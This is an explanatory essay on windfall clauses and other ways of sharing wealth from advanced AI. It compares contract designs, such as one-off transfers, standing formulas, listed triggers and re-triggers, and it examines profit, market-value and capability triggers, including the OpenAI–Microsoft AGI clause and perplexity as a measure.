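# Sharing wealth from advanced AI: should the terms be fixed at signing or reopened by new discoveries?

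## What the windfall clause is and why it is signed early

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extremely large profits. The company makes the promise while such profits are still a remote prospect, and it pays little or nothing unless they arrive. Supporters think that advanced AI could one day do much of the world's paid work, and that the proceeds could then go to the shareholders of a handful of firms. Taxes might capture some of the money, but mostly for the countries where those firms are based, while a windfall clause could send a share to everyone else.

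The company has to write its promise before anyone knows what the technology will do. Whether the terms should be permanent or be reopened after a major new discovery depends a good deal on the reasons for signing early.

### From a passage in a book to a draft contract

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on what might happen if machines became smarter than people. Bostrom wanted AI developers to accept a "common good principle", under which anyone who builds superintelligence does so only for the benefit of all humanity. A firm could follow this principle and still pay its shareholders as usual from profits below a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, while sharing everything above it equally among all people. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm next to nothing, because any particular firm was very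 unlikely to reach the ceiling. According to the chapter summary in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, he also wanted cooperation to begin early, while nobody knew who would gain most from it.

For some years nobody developed the idea much further. In a 2020 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe recalled that people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked it but worried about the law. Company directors owe duties to their shareholders, and a promise to give away a fortune looks like a breach of those duties. O'Keefe, then an intern at the institute, studied the legal question in the summer of 2018 and decided that it was not a particularly hard case. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short conference paper, set out the proposal, and a report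 of the same name (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it at length.

The signatories would be firms that build or use AI capable of earning such profits. A state or a university could in principle sign, but the 2020 report concentrates on private companies because they led the field. The other party to the contract would be a distributor, which takes the money and passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three kinds of distributor without choosing among them: a fund whose expert managers make grants to whatever raises human welfare most, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals.

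No law compels a firm to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it feasible to persuade a small number of companies, but saw no near-term prospect of a tax that governments would both enforce and share out worldwide. A company that signs might gain goodwill from customers and staff, and gentler treatment from governments that could otherwise tax it heavily or seize its assets. Once it has signed, the promise is binding. The 2020 report argues that American courts would enforce it as an ordinary contract or, failing that, as a charitable pledge.

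The promise is also conditional, because the heavy duties arise only at windfall level, which O'Keefe and colleagues put at annual profits of about 1% or more of gross world product (the combined output of all the world's economies in a year). The event or measurement that makes a payment due is called the trigger. Theirs is profit, though O'Keefe has since leaned towards market value, which firms have less reason to push down.

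### The windfall function

A formula called the windfall function sets how much a signatory owes. The version O'Keefe and colleagues offered as an illustration works like an income tax. Each year the firm calculates its pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, and each slice of that share has its own rate.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice | Slice of a $5 trillion profit | Amount owed |
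|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | none | $0 |

The two right-hand columns follow the 2020 report's example, in which a firm earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion. Both figures are in 2010 dollars, and the second is a forecast by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of the world economy. It pays 1% on the next $2.412 trillion, up to the $2.68 trillion that equals 1% of the world economy, and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits.

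Because each rate applies only to its own slice of profits, the amount owed rises without a sudden jump. A firm whose profits equal 1% of world output owes 0.9% of them. At 2% of world output it owes about 10% of its profits, and at 10% of world output about 18%.

These thresholds are very high. In 2018 gross world product was about $86 trillion, so a firm would have owed nothing on its first $86 billion of profit. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $111 billion that year, or 0.129% of world output, and would have owed 1% of the excess, about $250 million. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion, about 0.07% of world output, and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history whose profits had reached the third band.

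The profit threshold has risen with world output since then, and a high valuation does not count toward it. Investors valued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026 (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*), but that figure reflects what they expect of later years. Under the illustrative function, Anthropic would owe nothing until its profit in a single year passed 0.1% of world output.

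O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause with six aims. The first is transparency, so the clause uses familiar tax-style bands that let outsiders easily check what a firm owes. Scale-sensitivity means that the amount depends on the size of the world economy in the year of payment, and adequacy means that the sums are large enough to matter against the lost jobs and inequality that motivate the clause. "Pre-windfall commitment" means that firms start making small payments well before a windfall. These payments fall in the 1% band, which roughly matches what a large American company already gives to charity. They get both sides used to the arrangement and make it harder for a firm to claim later that it never meant to bind itself. Incentive alignment requires that a firm always keep more by earning more, and competitiveness requires that signatories not fall behind rivals who stayed out.

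The formula ties what a firm owes to its profit as a share of world output, so it adjusts to the size of the future economy without anybody having to reopen the contract. Suppose AI swells the world economy of 2060 to $600 trillion instead of $268 trillion. The same $5 trillion profit is then only 0.83% of output, and the firm owes $44 billion rather than $488 billion. That may not be enough, because AI that more than doubled the economy might also displace far more workers, and the formula doesn't account for displacement.

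The 1% band rests on a guess that profits will grow gradually. O'Keefe and colleagues thought profits were unlikely to jump quickly from the first band to the third, so a signatory would have plenty of practice with small payments before the large ones began. The examples of Aramco and Apple give no reason to doubt this. But a sudden breakthrough in AI could make profits jump that quickly, and the signatory would then owe an enormous payment without having practiced on small ones.

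### The case for signing early

One reason to sign early is price. Lawyers and economists say a decision is judged *ex ante* if it is judged before anyone knows the outcome, and *ex post* if it is judged afterwards. In the 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues gave "ex ante" a more demanding sense for the clause, which is that it should be in force before any individual AI firm has a serious prospect of extreme profits.

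The firm in the 2060 example loses $488 billion a year once it has the windfall, but the expected cost of the promise is far lower when the firm signs early. Suppose, optimistically, that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of ending up in that position and, for simplicity, that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the whole stream of payments is worth $64.9 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing it costs the firm about $649 million. That is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year. It is a lot of money, but a big company could afford it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a mathematical model of firms racing to build AI, relies on the same reasoning: a firm that joins while a windfall is improbable signs away little of its expected revenue.

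If the firm waits until 2040, when the chance of a windfall is assumed to be one in two, and the other assumptions hold, the same commitment costs about $297 billion. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that the clock was ticking for this reason. If the expected date of advanced AI does not change, each year of delay makes the commitment more expensive and a rational firm less likely to make it. A firm might still sign late on softer terms. The 2020 report suggests a possible version in which firms with better prospects promise smaller shares, because a given promise costs them more. The public would then receive a smaller share because of the delay.

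Company law also favors signing early. Many large American companies fall under Delaware law, where courts mostly leave directors' honest business decisions alone and judge them by what the directors could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options, when the whole company had recently been worth only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion on them before tax. In hindsight that is an absurd sum for running a small start-up, but the grant was probably reasonable when it was made.

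This defence may not hold if a company signs late. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that merely agreeing to a clause could breach the directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent, and that a court might depart from precedent because the contract is so novel. Signing early helps with the second problem too, because on their reading of Delaware law shareholders have about three years from signing to bring a challenge, and that period would normally end long before large sums were at stake.

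O'Keefe and colleagues also favoured signing early because they expected better decisions while economic circumstances are "calm" than at a time "when some actors are much richer and others are resentful". People can more easily look beyond their own interests when they have no fortune yet to defend, and a firm that already has one can spend part of it on escaping the promise. This is plausible, though the 2020 report offers it as a judgement and does not test it against past negotiations. The small early payments help in the same way, to a lesser degree, because the distributors have to settle their procedures while the sums are still too small to fight over.

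Some of that calm has probably gone already. In October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company if its stockholders approved. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had also promised the public a share of its profits. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that the companies had not yet decided how their schemes would work, how open the schemes would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. These promises come late by the strict standard of the 2019 paper, because a company worth close to a trillion dollars arguably has a serious prospect of extreme profits, and outsiders can already make a fair guess at who the rich parties will be.

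Signing early has drawbacks for both the firm and the public. One commenter on *FHI Report*, the online post that announced the proposal, pointed out that a company might sign while the expected cost is low and then have much less incentive to innovate once the cost is large. For the public, the 2020 report notes in a footnote that, to the extent the clause replaces a later tax, society makes the trade-off "without the benefit of knowledge of future economic conditions".

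O'Keefe and colleagues left one question to be decided later, namely whether a given tax on the windfall should replace the clause. They thought that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should replace it, but not a badly designed national one. They doubted that anyone could write that distinction into a contract in advance, so they suggested that an independent body might rule on it when the case arose.

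"The Windfall Clause" makes no such provision for the windfall function. A signatory would owe whatever the bands and rates produced, and those bands were designed with the AI and the companies of about 2019 in mind. The wealth, if it comes, may come from discoveries that nobody had described when the parties signed. Should a formula written without knowledge of those discoveries settle who gets what, or should the discoveries reopen the question?

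## What "fixed at signing" and "re-triggered" can mean

People can easily misunderstand each other about when an agreement is fixed. O'Keefe and colleagues call the windfall clause an ex ante commitment. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, call it ex post, because it pays out little until one company has already accumulated extreme wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues are referring to when the company makes the promise and Huang and Manning to when it pays, so they do not disagree about how the clause works.

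The parties to a wealth-sharing agreement can settle several terms at signing or later: how much changes hands, at what rate, after what event, who pays, who receives, and who judges disputes. Someone who wants the terms "fixed at signing" may want all of these settled then, or only one or two. "Re-triggered" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a payment falls due automatically or that the parties start a new round of bargaining.

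Suppose a company is worth 100 (say, billions of dollars) when it signs. Everyone expects it to make a certain discovery, and when it does, its value rises to 1,000. Some years later it makes another discovery that no one who signed expected, and its value rises to 10,000. The public's share is 20% throughout. The example leaves out interest, taxes, and the drop in a company's value when it gives money away.

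### Cash or shares, handed over once

A one-off transfer is money or shares handed over once, with no later claim. If the company pays in cash, signing settles everything, including the amount, so nobody has to judge later whether a triggering event has occurred. The public receives 20, which is 0.2% of the company's value once it is worth 10,000. The public would still have the 20 if both discoveries had failed and the company had gone bankrupt.

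A transfer of shares also happens once, but it fixes only the fraction of the company that changes hands, not its later value. If the company hands over 20% of its shares, they are worth 20 on the day, 200 after the expected discovery and 2,000 after the surprise. Their value changes with the company's without any new trigger, so nobody has to decide what counts as a discovery or how important it is. Someone who opposes ever reopening the terms could accept this design, and so could someone who wants the public to gain from discoveries nobody foresaw.

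In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive had proposed giving the US government about 5% of the company, as Morin (2026) recounts in a newsletter. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the same stake would be worth about $426 billion without a new agreement. Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and their value would grow in the same way for as long as the fund kept them.

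Some people prefer shares because they expect ownership to last. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* argues that any transfer paid out of AI profits "lasts only as long as it stays politically convenient", while part-owners have a claim that others can't easily take away. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, also relies on property rights, though he wants people and governments around the world to buy shares in AI companies rather than receive them as a gift. He notes that the US Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, whereas the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, including foreigners' shares. This is a good reason to prefer shares to a deal between governments, but a weaker reason to prefer them to a windfall clause, since Bostrom thinks American law protects commercial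 contracts well too.

The figure of 2,000 is a best case, because companies issue new shares to raise money and pay staff. If this one doubled its share count before the surprise, the public's 20% would shrink to 10%, worth 1,000. The company could promise to keep topping the public up to 20%, but then it would owe the public more shares each time it issued new ones, and the transfer would no longer be a one-off.

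The public also has to hold on to its shares. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) is an essay about deals made before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. It gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. If the recipients in the invented example sell on the first day, they get 20, the same as if they had taken cash.

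Giving up shares costs the company more than making a conditional promise. O'Keefe and colleagues compared their clause with a fund that takes shares in AI companies straight away. They noted that an earlier obligation is more probable and so costs more in expectation. The company in the example gives up a fifth of its shares even if neither discovery happens.

### Formulas and listed events

A standing formula is a rule written at signing that computes later payments from later results. Suppose the company owes 20% of any value above 500. It owes nothing at signing, 100 after the expected discovery (20% of 500), and 1,900 in all after the surprise (20% of 9,500). The drafters set the rate, the threshold, the thing to measure and the payer at signing, but the date and amount of payments depend on later results. They can also leave the choice of recipients until later. The windfall function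 is a standing formula based on profits.

A formula can work through a company's shares instead of cash payments. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a company could create new shares for a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a certain level. Or it could limit what each share may earn and give the rest away, much as OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In the example, anyone who invested at signing has made exactly 100 times their money when the company reaches 10,000, so a cap at OpenAI's level would give the public nothing.

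A listed trigger is a future event, named in the agreement, that sets off a payment. The parties fix the event, the rate and the payer when they sign. If the agreement lists only the expected discovery and takes 20% of the company's value at that moment, the public receives 200. It gets nothing from the surprise discovery, even though that adds ten times as much value.

This design works best when the event is easy to recognize. O'Keefe and colleagues mention American local governments that help pay for a sports arena and write a "windfall clause" into the contract, so that the public gets something back if the owners sell the team for a very high price. It is much harder to tell when a company has reached a given level of AI than when a team has been sold, so the parties may also have to name someone to decide.

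Microsoft and OpenAI did name a triggering event, AGI, but it would have ended payments rather than started them. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that these payments were once due to last only until OpenAI achieved AGI. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports that under the October 2025 version of the deal, an independent panel had to verify AGI before certain terms changed.

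The companies dropped this arrangement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Quartz (2026), relaying a report by CNBC, put the percentage at 20%. The renegotiation replaced a listed trigger with a standing formula, which Microsoft said would be more predictable. The cap makes the formula somewhat less responsive. With a cap of 500, the formula in the example would pay the public 500 after the surprise instead of 1,900.

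### A judge chosen in advance, or new bargaining

Under an open re-trigger, a discovery that the agreement did not describe leads to a new division of the wealth. At signing, the parties choose who will decide the division, or the standard for deciding it, and the company commits to accepting the result. They may leave the rate undecided. Suppose the decision-maker awards the public 20% of the value added at each stage. The public gets 20 at signing, 180 after the expected discovery and 1,800 after the unexpected one, for a total of 2,000.

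The shareholding also yielded 2,000, but without a ruling. For the public to get that much here, the judge must find that the surprise is a new discovery and then work out how much of the company's growth came from it. The company will probably argue that it merely found a new use for the old discovery. If the judge agrees, the public gets only 200.

The main case for leaving such decisions to a judge comes from O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a legal report written around 2019. It concludes that an agreement made before advanced AI may keep to its purpose only if the parties agree at the start to be bound by some decisions made later, when people know more. The parties can limit those decisions by setting standards for them at signing. On this view, an open re-trigger is also a firm commitment, because the company gives up its right to refuse later, as it does with a cash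 transfer or a standing formula. A cash transfer fixes an amount, a standing formula fixes a rule, and an open re-trigger fixes who will judge.

Forethought suggests that the parties might let an agreed future AI model act as judge and cancel their deal if it finds that they seriously misjudged the terms. The model would have to assess the deal by what the parties could have known at signing, not by whether one side now regrets it. This power would not cover the surprise in the example, because nobody made a mistake in failing to foresee it. An open re-trigger therefore has to give its judge wider power.

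Renegotiation means setting new terms later by bargaining, with no earlier rule deciding the result. At signing, the parties may agree on when they will talk or what event will reopen talks, but not on what they will get. In the example, no one can put a figure on the payment, because the company might offer nothing or might offer 3,000 for fear of a tax of 5,000. An agreement to "revisit the terms" after a major discovery could be either an open re-trigger or a renegotiation, depending on what happens if the two sides can't agree. Under an open re-trigger the judge decides, while in a renegotiation the company can keep to the old terms or, if those have lapsed, pay nothing.

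The table shows how much the public has received in total, or holds in shares, at each stage.

| Design | At signing (company worth 100) | After the expected discovery (1,000) | After the surprise (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off transfer of cash | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One-off transfer of shares | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Standing formula, 20% of value above 500 | 0 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Listed trigger, expected discovery only | 0 | 200 | 200 |
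| Open re-trigger, 20% of each stage | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Renegotiation | depends on bargaining | depends on bargaining | depends on bargaining |

### A company that never signed

These figures all assume that the company that signed also makes the surprise discovery. Suppose instead that it stays worth 1,000, and a company founded after the signing makes the discovery and becomes worth 10,000. A contract binds only its parties, so the public collects nothing from the new company under any design in the table. It keeps only what it had after the expected discovery, which is at most 200.

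If the newcomer's product ruins the older company, the public may be left with worthless shares, though any cash the public has already received is safe. Shares in one company are a poor way to benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. The OpenAI proposal partly addresses this problem, because it envisages other leading American developers giving similar stakes to the same fund. But the fund would still have no claim on a company founded the year after.

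The results change if the designs are laws rather than contracts. A law that applied the standing formula to every company would collect 1,900 from the newcomer, and a law that let a public body take 20% of the value of any major discovery would collect 2,000. A law with a listed trigger would collect nothing, because the surprise is not on the list. A law that took cash or shares once, from the companies that existed on a certain day, would also collect nothing from the newcomer. Lawmakers could demand 20% of the shares of every new AI company at its founding, and the newcomer's shares would end up worth 2,000, but this would be a standing rule rather than a one-off transfer. Renegotiation would have no old agreement to start from, though a government could still bargain with the newcomer by threatening to tax it.

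O'Keefe and colleagues addressed some of the ways wealth might pass from a company that signed to one that did not. A signatory might move its profits to a subsidiary, so they would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. It might also sell its AI to an outsider, but the sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe the usual share of it under the clause. Shareholders would therefore lose by selling the AI for less than it was worth.

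This argument is convincing when both sides know what the AI is worth, but they don't know that before a surprise discovery. The company in the example might sell a small laboratory for 50, in good faith, and the laboratory might then make the discovery that adds 9,000. The clause would cover only the 50. It also wouldn't cover the company's own researchers if they left to start a rival. O'Keefe and colleagues also accepted as valid the concern that investors might prefer companies that had not signed, which would make a non-signatory more likely to make such a discovery first.

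Tax laws have limits too, since a country can tax only the companies within its reach and will mostly spend the money at home. But a government can still tax a company that has signed a windfall clause, because no private contract can prevent it. In an online discussion of his proposal, Bostrom said that governments could add new tax brackets on top of wide shareholding, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, as long as rates stayed well below 100%.

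### Discoveries that a formula misses or misjudges

When the signatory makes both discoveries, the standing formula yields 1,900 and the open re-trigger yields 2,000. The difference is only 1% of the company's final value. A formula whose terms are all fixed can still respond to discoveries that nobody imagined. The important dispute is over discoveries that the formula doesn't cover or values wrongly.

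A formula misses a discovery when the benefits do not show up in what it measures. The newcomer is one example. Another is a company that keeps a discovery to itself and uses it to gain political influence rather than profit. Huang and Manning worry that whoever owns such productive AI would have "scarcely imaginable" power, and O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that their clause shares profits but not control of the technology.

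A formula can measure a discovery's value correctly and still charge the wrong amount. In the example, the public gets the same 1,900 whether the surprise is a cure for cancer or a machine that puts half the workforce out of a job. A judge who could set the rate could take 40% of the added 9,000, or 3,600, for the machine and much less for the cure. The drafters could achieve some of this without a judge by writing the unemployment rate into the formula, but only for harms they have thought of. The company, however, may reasonably fear a judge who can choose any rate more than a formula it can read before it signs.

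Almost nobody seems to have asked directly whether such terms should be final or reopen after a discovery. Forethought comes closest, though it mainly considers a deal between great powers such as the United States and China, rather than a company's promise to the public. The two countries could agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which will pull ahead. Or they could use what Forethought calls "staged renegotiation", in which the first deal covers only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and the parties commit to negotiate again near the end of that period.

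Forethought sees an advantage in the staged version because each side risks less by signing. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. That provision may have made the treaty possible. However, if one side is much stronger when the new talks begin, the new terms will favor it. Both sides can also see the deadline coming, so they may race for a better bargaining position and wreck the original deal. Overall, Forethought is most enthusiastic about deals with safeguards that powers make while they are still uncertain.

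These objections apply to renegotiation more than to an open re-trigger. In Forethought's staged version, the deal reopens on fixed dates, so a discovery in the second year might not lead to new terms for almost 18 years, and the side that made it could grow stronger in the meantime. An open re-trigger could take effect at once, and the parties would have chosen the judge before either had an advantage. It would still fail if the stronger side could ignore the judge.

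## Which event should set off a payment

Whatever the parties fix at signing, someone has to be able to tell later when a payment is due. In the invented example, everyone agreed that the company's value had gone from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. Real drafters have to pick something to measure, and the company that owes the money usually controls much of the evidence. They also have to consider timing, because a payment that arrives long after a company has become dominant may be too late for the people whose jobs it took, and one that falls due too early comes before the company has the cash to pay it.

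### Profits

A company with huge profits can afford to pay, and its auditors already check those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues count profits before tax, so a company can't reduce what it owes under the clause by arranging its tax affairs.

A signatory can reduce what it owes by spending. Suppose the world economy is $100 trillion and a signatory is on course for $2 trillion in profit this year. Under the bands of the illustrative windfall function, it would owe $209 billion. If it spends another $1 trillion on research before the year ends, its profit falls to $1 trillion and it owes only $9 billion, because American accounting rules count most research spending as a cost in the year it happens. This is legitimate, and the research may well lead to larger profits, from which the public would collect more. But a company that kept reinvesting could come to own much of the world's computing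 capacity without reporting a windfall.

Moving profits between years can also reduce the total a company owes. A company that makes $2 trillion in one year and nothing in the next owes $209 billion, but if it makes $1 trillion in each year, it owes $18 billion in total. Drafters could remove the incentive to shift profits by applying the bands to average profits over several years, though the public would then get less from a single unusually profitable year.

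Reported profit also depends on accounting estimates. A company that buys $600 billion of chips spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. If it expects to use them for six years, the chips reduce its profit by $100 billion a year, compared with $200 billion a year for three years, and nothing after that, if it expects to use them for only three. Auditors will reject an unreasonable estimate, but nobody really knows how long an AI chip will stay useful when better ones keep arriving.

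Revenue is harder to push down. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are a share of its revenue, so OpenAI can't shrink them by spending more on research. But a company may have large revenues and no wealth to share. At a rate of 20%, a company with $10 billion of revenue and $15 billion of costs would owe $2 billion on top of its $5 billion loss.

### Market value

O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he leaned towards market value because firms can spend their profits or move them around, whereas pushing down their own share price is much harder and less tempting. This seems right for most companies, since executives often hold a lot of shares and a company that needs to raise money wants to sell its shares at a high price.

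A market-value trigger also handles the reinvestment problem. If investors think the extra $1 trillion of research will pay off, the company's market value won't fall by $1 trillion and may rise. The trigger can therefore apply to a company that is gaining enormous wealth while reporting little profit.

A company could still keep its value below the threshold by paying dividends. A $200 billion dividend lowers the company's value by about $200 billion without making its shareholders poorer. The company could also split into two companies that each stay below the threshold. A careful contract would have to add back the dividends and count the two companies together.

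A private company has no daily share price. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each. OpenAI also announced a partnership with Amazon and a deal for Nvidia's computing capacity, so two of the investors who agreed the price had other business with the company. The price may still be right, but it is weaker evidence than one at which thousands of people trade every day. A private company near its threshold might also delay its next sale of shares.

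The bigger weakness is that share prices depend on investors' expectations, which can change within days. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. The shares rose 17% that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Thomas Terrats reported in *Fortune* that they fell below $83 within a week. By December 4, they were about 45% above the offer price, according to *Fortune*.

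Suppose Anthropic had promised the public 1% of its market value, in cash, on the first day that value closed above $1.6 trillion. It would have owed $17.5 billion on its first day of trading. A week later it was worth less than $1.5 trillion, too little to trigger the payment. By December 4 it was worth about $2.2 trillion, and 1% of that was about $22 billion. Nothing that happened in those two weeks suggests that Anthropic's technology became less valuable and then much more valuable.

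The contract could use the average price over a year, but the public would wait at least a year for its money. Paying in shares is probably better. If Anthropic had handed over 1% of its shares on the first day, the stake would have fallen and recovered with the price, and neither side would have gained from the date the threshold happened to be crossed. Shares also suit a company whose market value far exceeds its profits, since it may not have $17.5 billion in spare cash.

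### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI has already moved from one kind of test to another. In March 2019 it created a company, controlled by its nonprofit, to raise money from investors. Its announcement, *OpenAI LP* (2019), capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that OpenAI expected lower caps for later investors. The nonprofit would own everything above the caps. O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI by 2020, noted that the nonprofit had to use this money for charitable purposes.

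This arrangement gave the nonprofit little from a moderate success and nearly everything from an extreme one. In 2023 *The Economist* reported that OpenAI had loosened it by letting the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times becomes a cap of more than 600 times after ten years.

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would drop the caps and give everyone ordinary stock. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". In other words, competition should keep any one company from making extreme profits. But if that is true, the caps would rarely have limited returns, so keeping them would have cost investors little. Investors had most to gain from removing the caps if they thought one company might still win by a wide margin.

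The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI said that day that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's statements that day did not give the number of shares.

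Suppose the old caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in all, and OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, while a 26% stake would bring in $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. But the foundation's stake is valuable even if OpenAI's profits never come close to the old caps.

The warrant depends on the share price, which can move differently from the company's total value. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion. The $730 billion valuation of February 2026 was 46% higher, and the share price had risen by roughly as much. The $110 billion of new investment then raised the company's value to $840 billion but didn't raise the share price, because investors got new shares for their money. A test based on total market value would count this kind of growth, while a test based on share price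 would not.

Tenfold growth over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. The long wait protects OpenAI's other shareholders from giving up equity because of brief enthusiasm. But the foundation can't expect the extra shares before 2040, even if AI transforms the economy by 2032. And if the share price rose twentyfold by 2035 but was only nine times its starting level in 2040, the foundation might get nothing extra, depending on the wording of the warrant.

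### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A trigger based on what AI can do could take effect before the profits arrive, and even before investors hear of the discovery. The AGI clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was this kind of trigger, and it affected both Microsoft's rights to the technology and OpenAI's payments.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI later said on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

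This gave one side the power to decide a question worth a great deal of money to both. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from denying that it had arrived. The charter's definition wouldn't have settled an argument between them, because it leaves unclear whether "most" work means most jobs, most tasks or most wages, and whether an AI that does the job well but needs a person to check it counts as highly autonomous. Under a wealth-sharing agreement, a company that had to pay upon reaching AGI would instead have a reason to deny that it had reached it.

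In December 2024 *The Information* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach it when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its early investors were entitled to. Disputes over a sum of money are easier to settle than disputes over what counts as "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's charter. But the financial definition turns a capability trigger into something close to a profit trigger. An AI could meet the charter's definition and still earn much less than $100 billion if rivals sold something similar for less.

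The October 2025 agreement moved the final decision from OpenAI to the independent panel. It also made a declaration of AGI less important. According to Microsoft's announcement, the company's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

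An independent panel keeps a party from judging its own case, but it doesn't make the question any clearer, and the announcement gave the panel no test to apply. The panel's verdict stopped affecting the payments in April 2026, when the companies agreed to the fixed end date and the cap. They later revised the partnership again, and *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft was giving up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

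The clause may have failed for reasons other than the lack of a way to measure AGI. Each side wanted other things from the new deal, and OpenAI got a limit on what it would pay. Still, the two companies knew more about OpenAI's technology than any public body is likely to, and they ended up preferring a date and a sum of money.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more exact measure of capability. The dispute that followed is about limits on AI development and not directly about sharing wealth, but its lesson about measurement applies to both. A company under such a limit gains by making its AI look weaker than it is, and so does a company that must pay once its AI becomes strong enough.

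Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for AI companies to slow down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for perplexity as a measure that developers could share. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it then predicts text that it hasn't seen, and lower numbers are better. To calculate it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the "loss", and raises *e* to that power.

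KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's internal source code. If that figure uses natural logarithms, the perplexity is about 2.7, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model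 IQ". The post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and a payment trigger would need answers to the same questions.

Perplexity has advantages for a long contract. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observed that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. If a contract named a benchmark at signing, every model might pass it ten years later.

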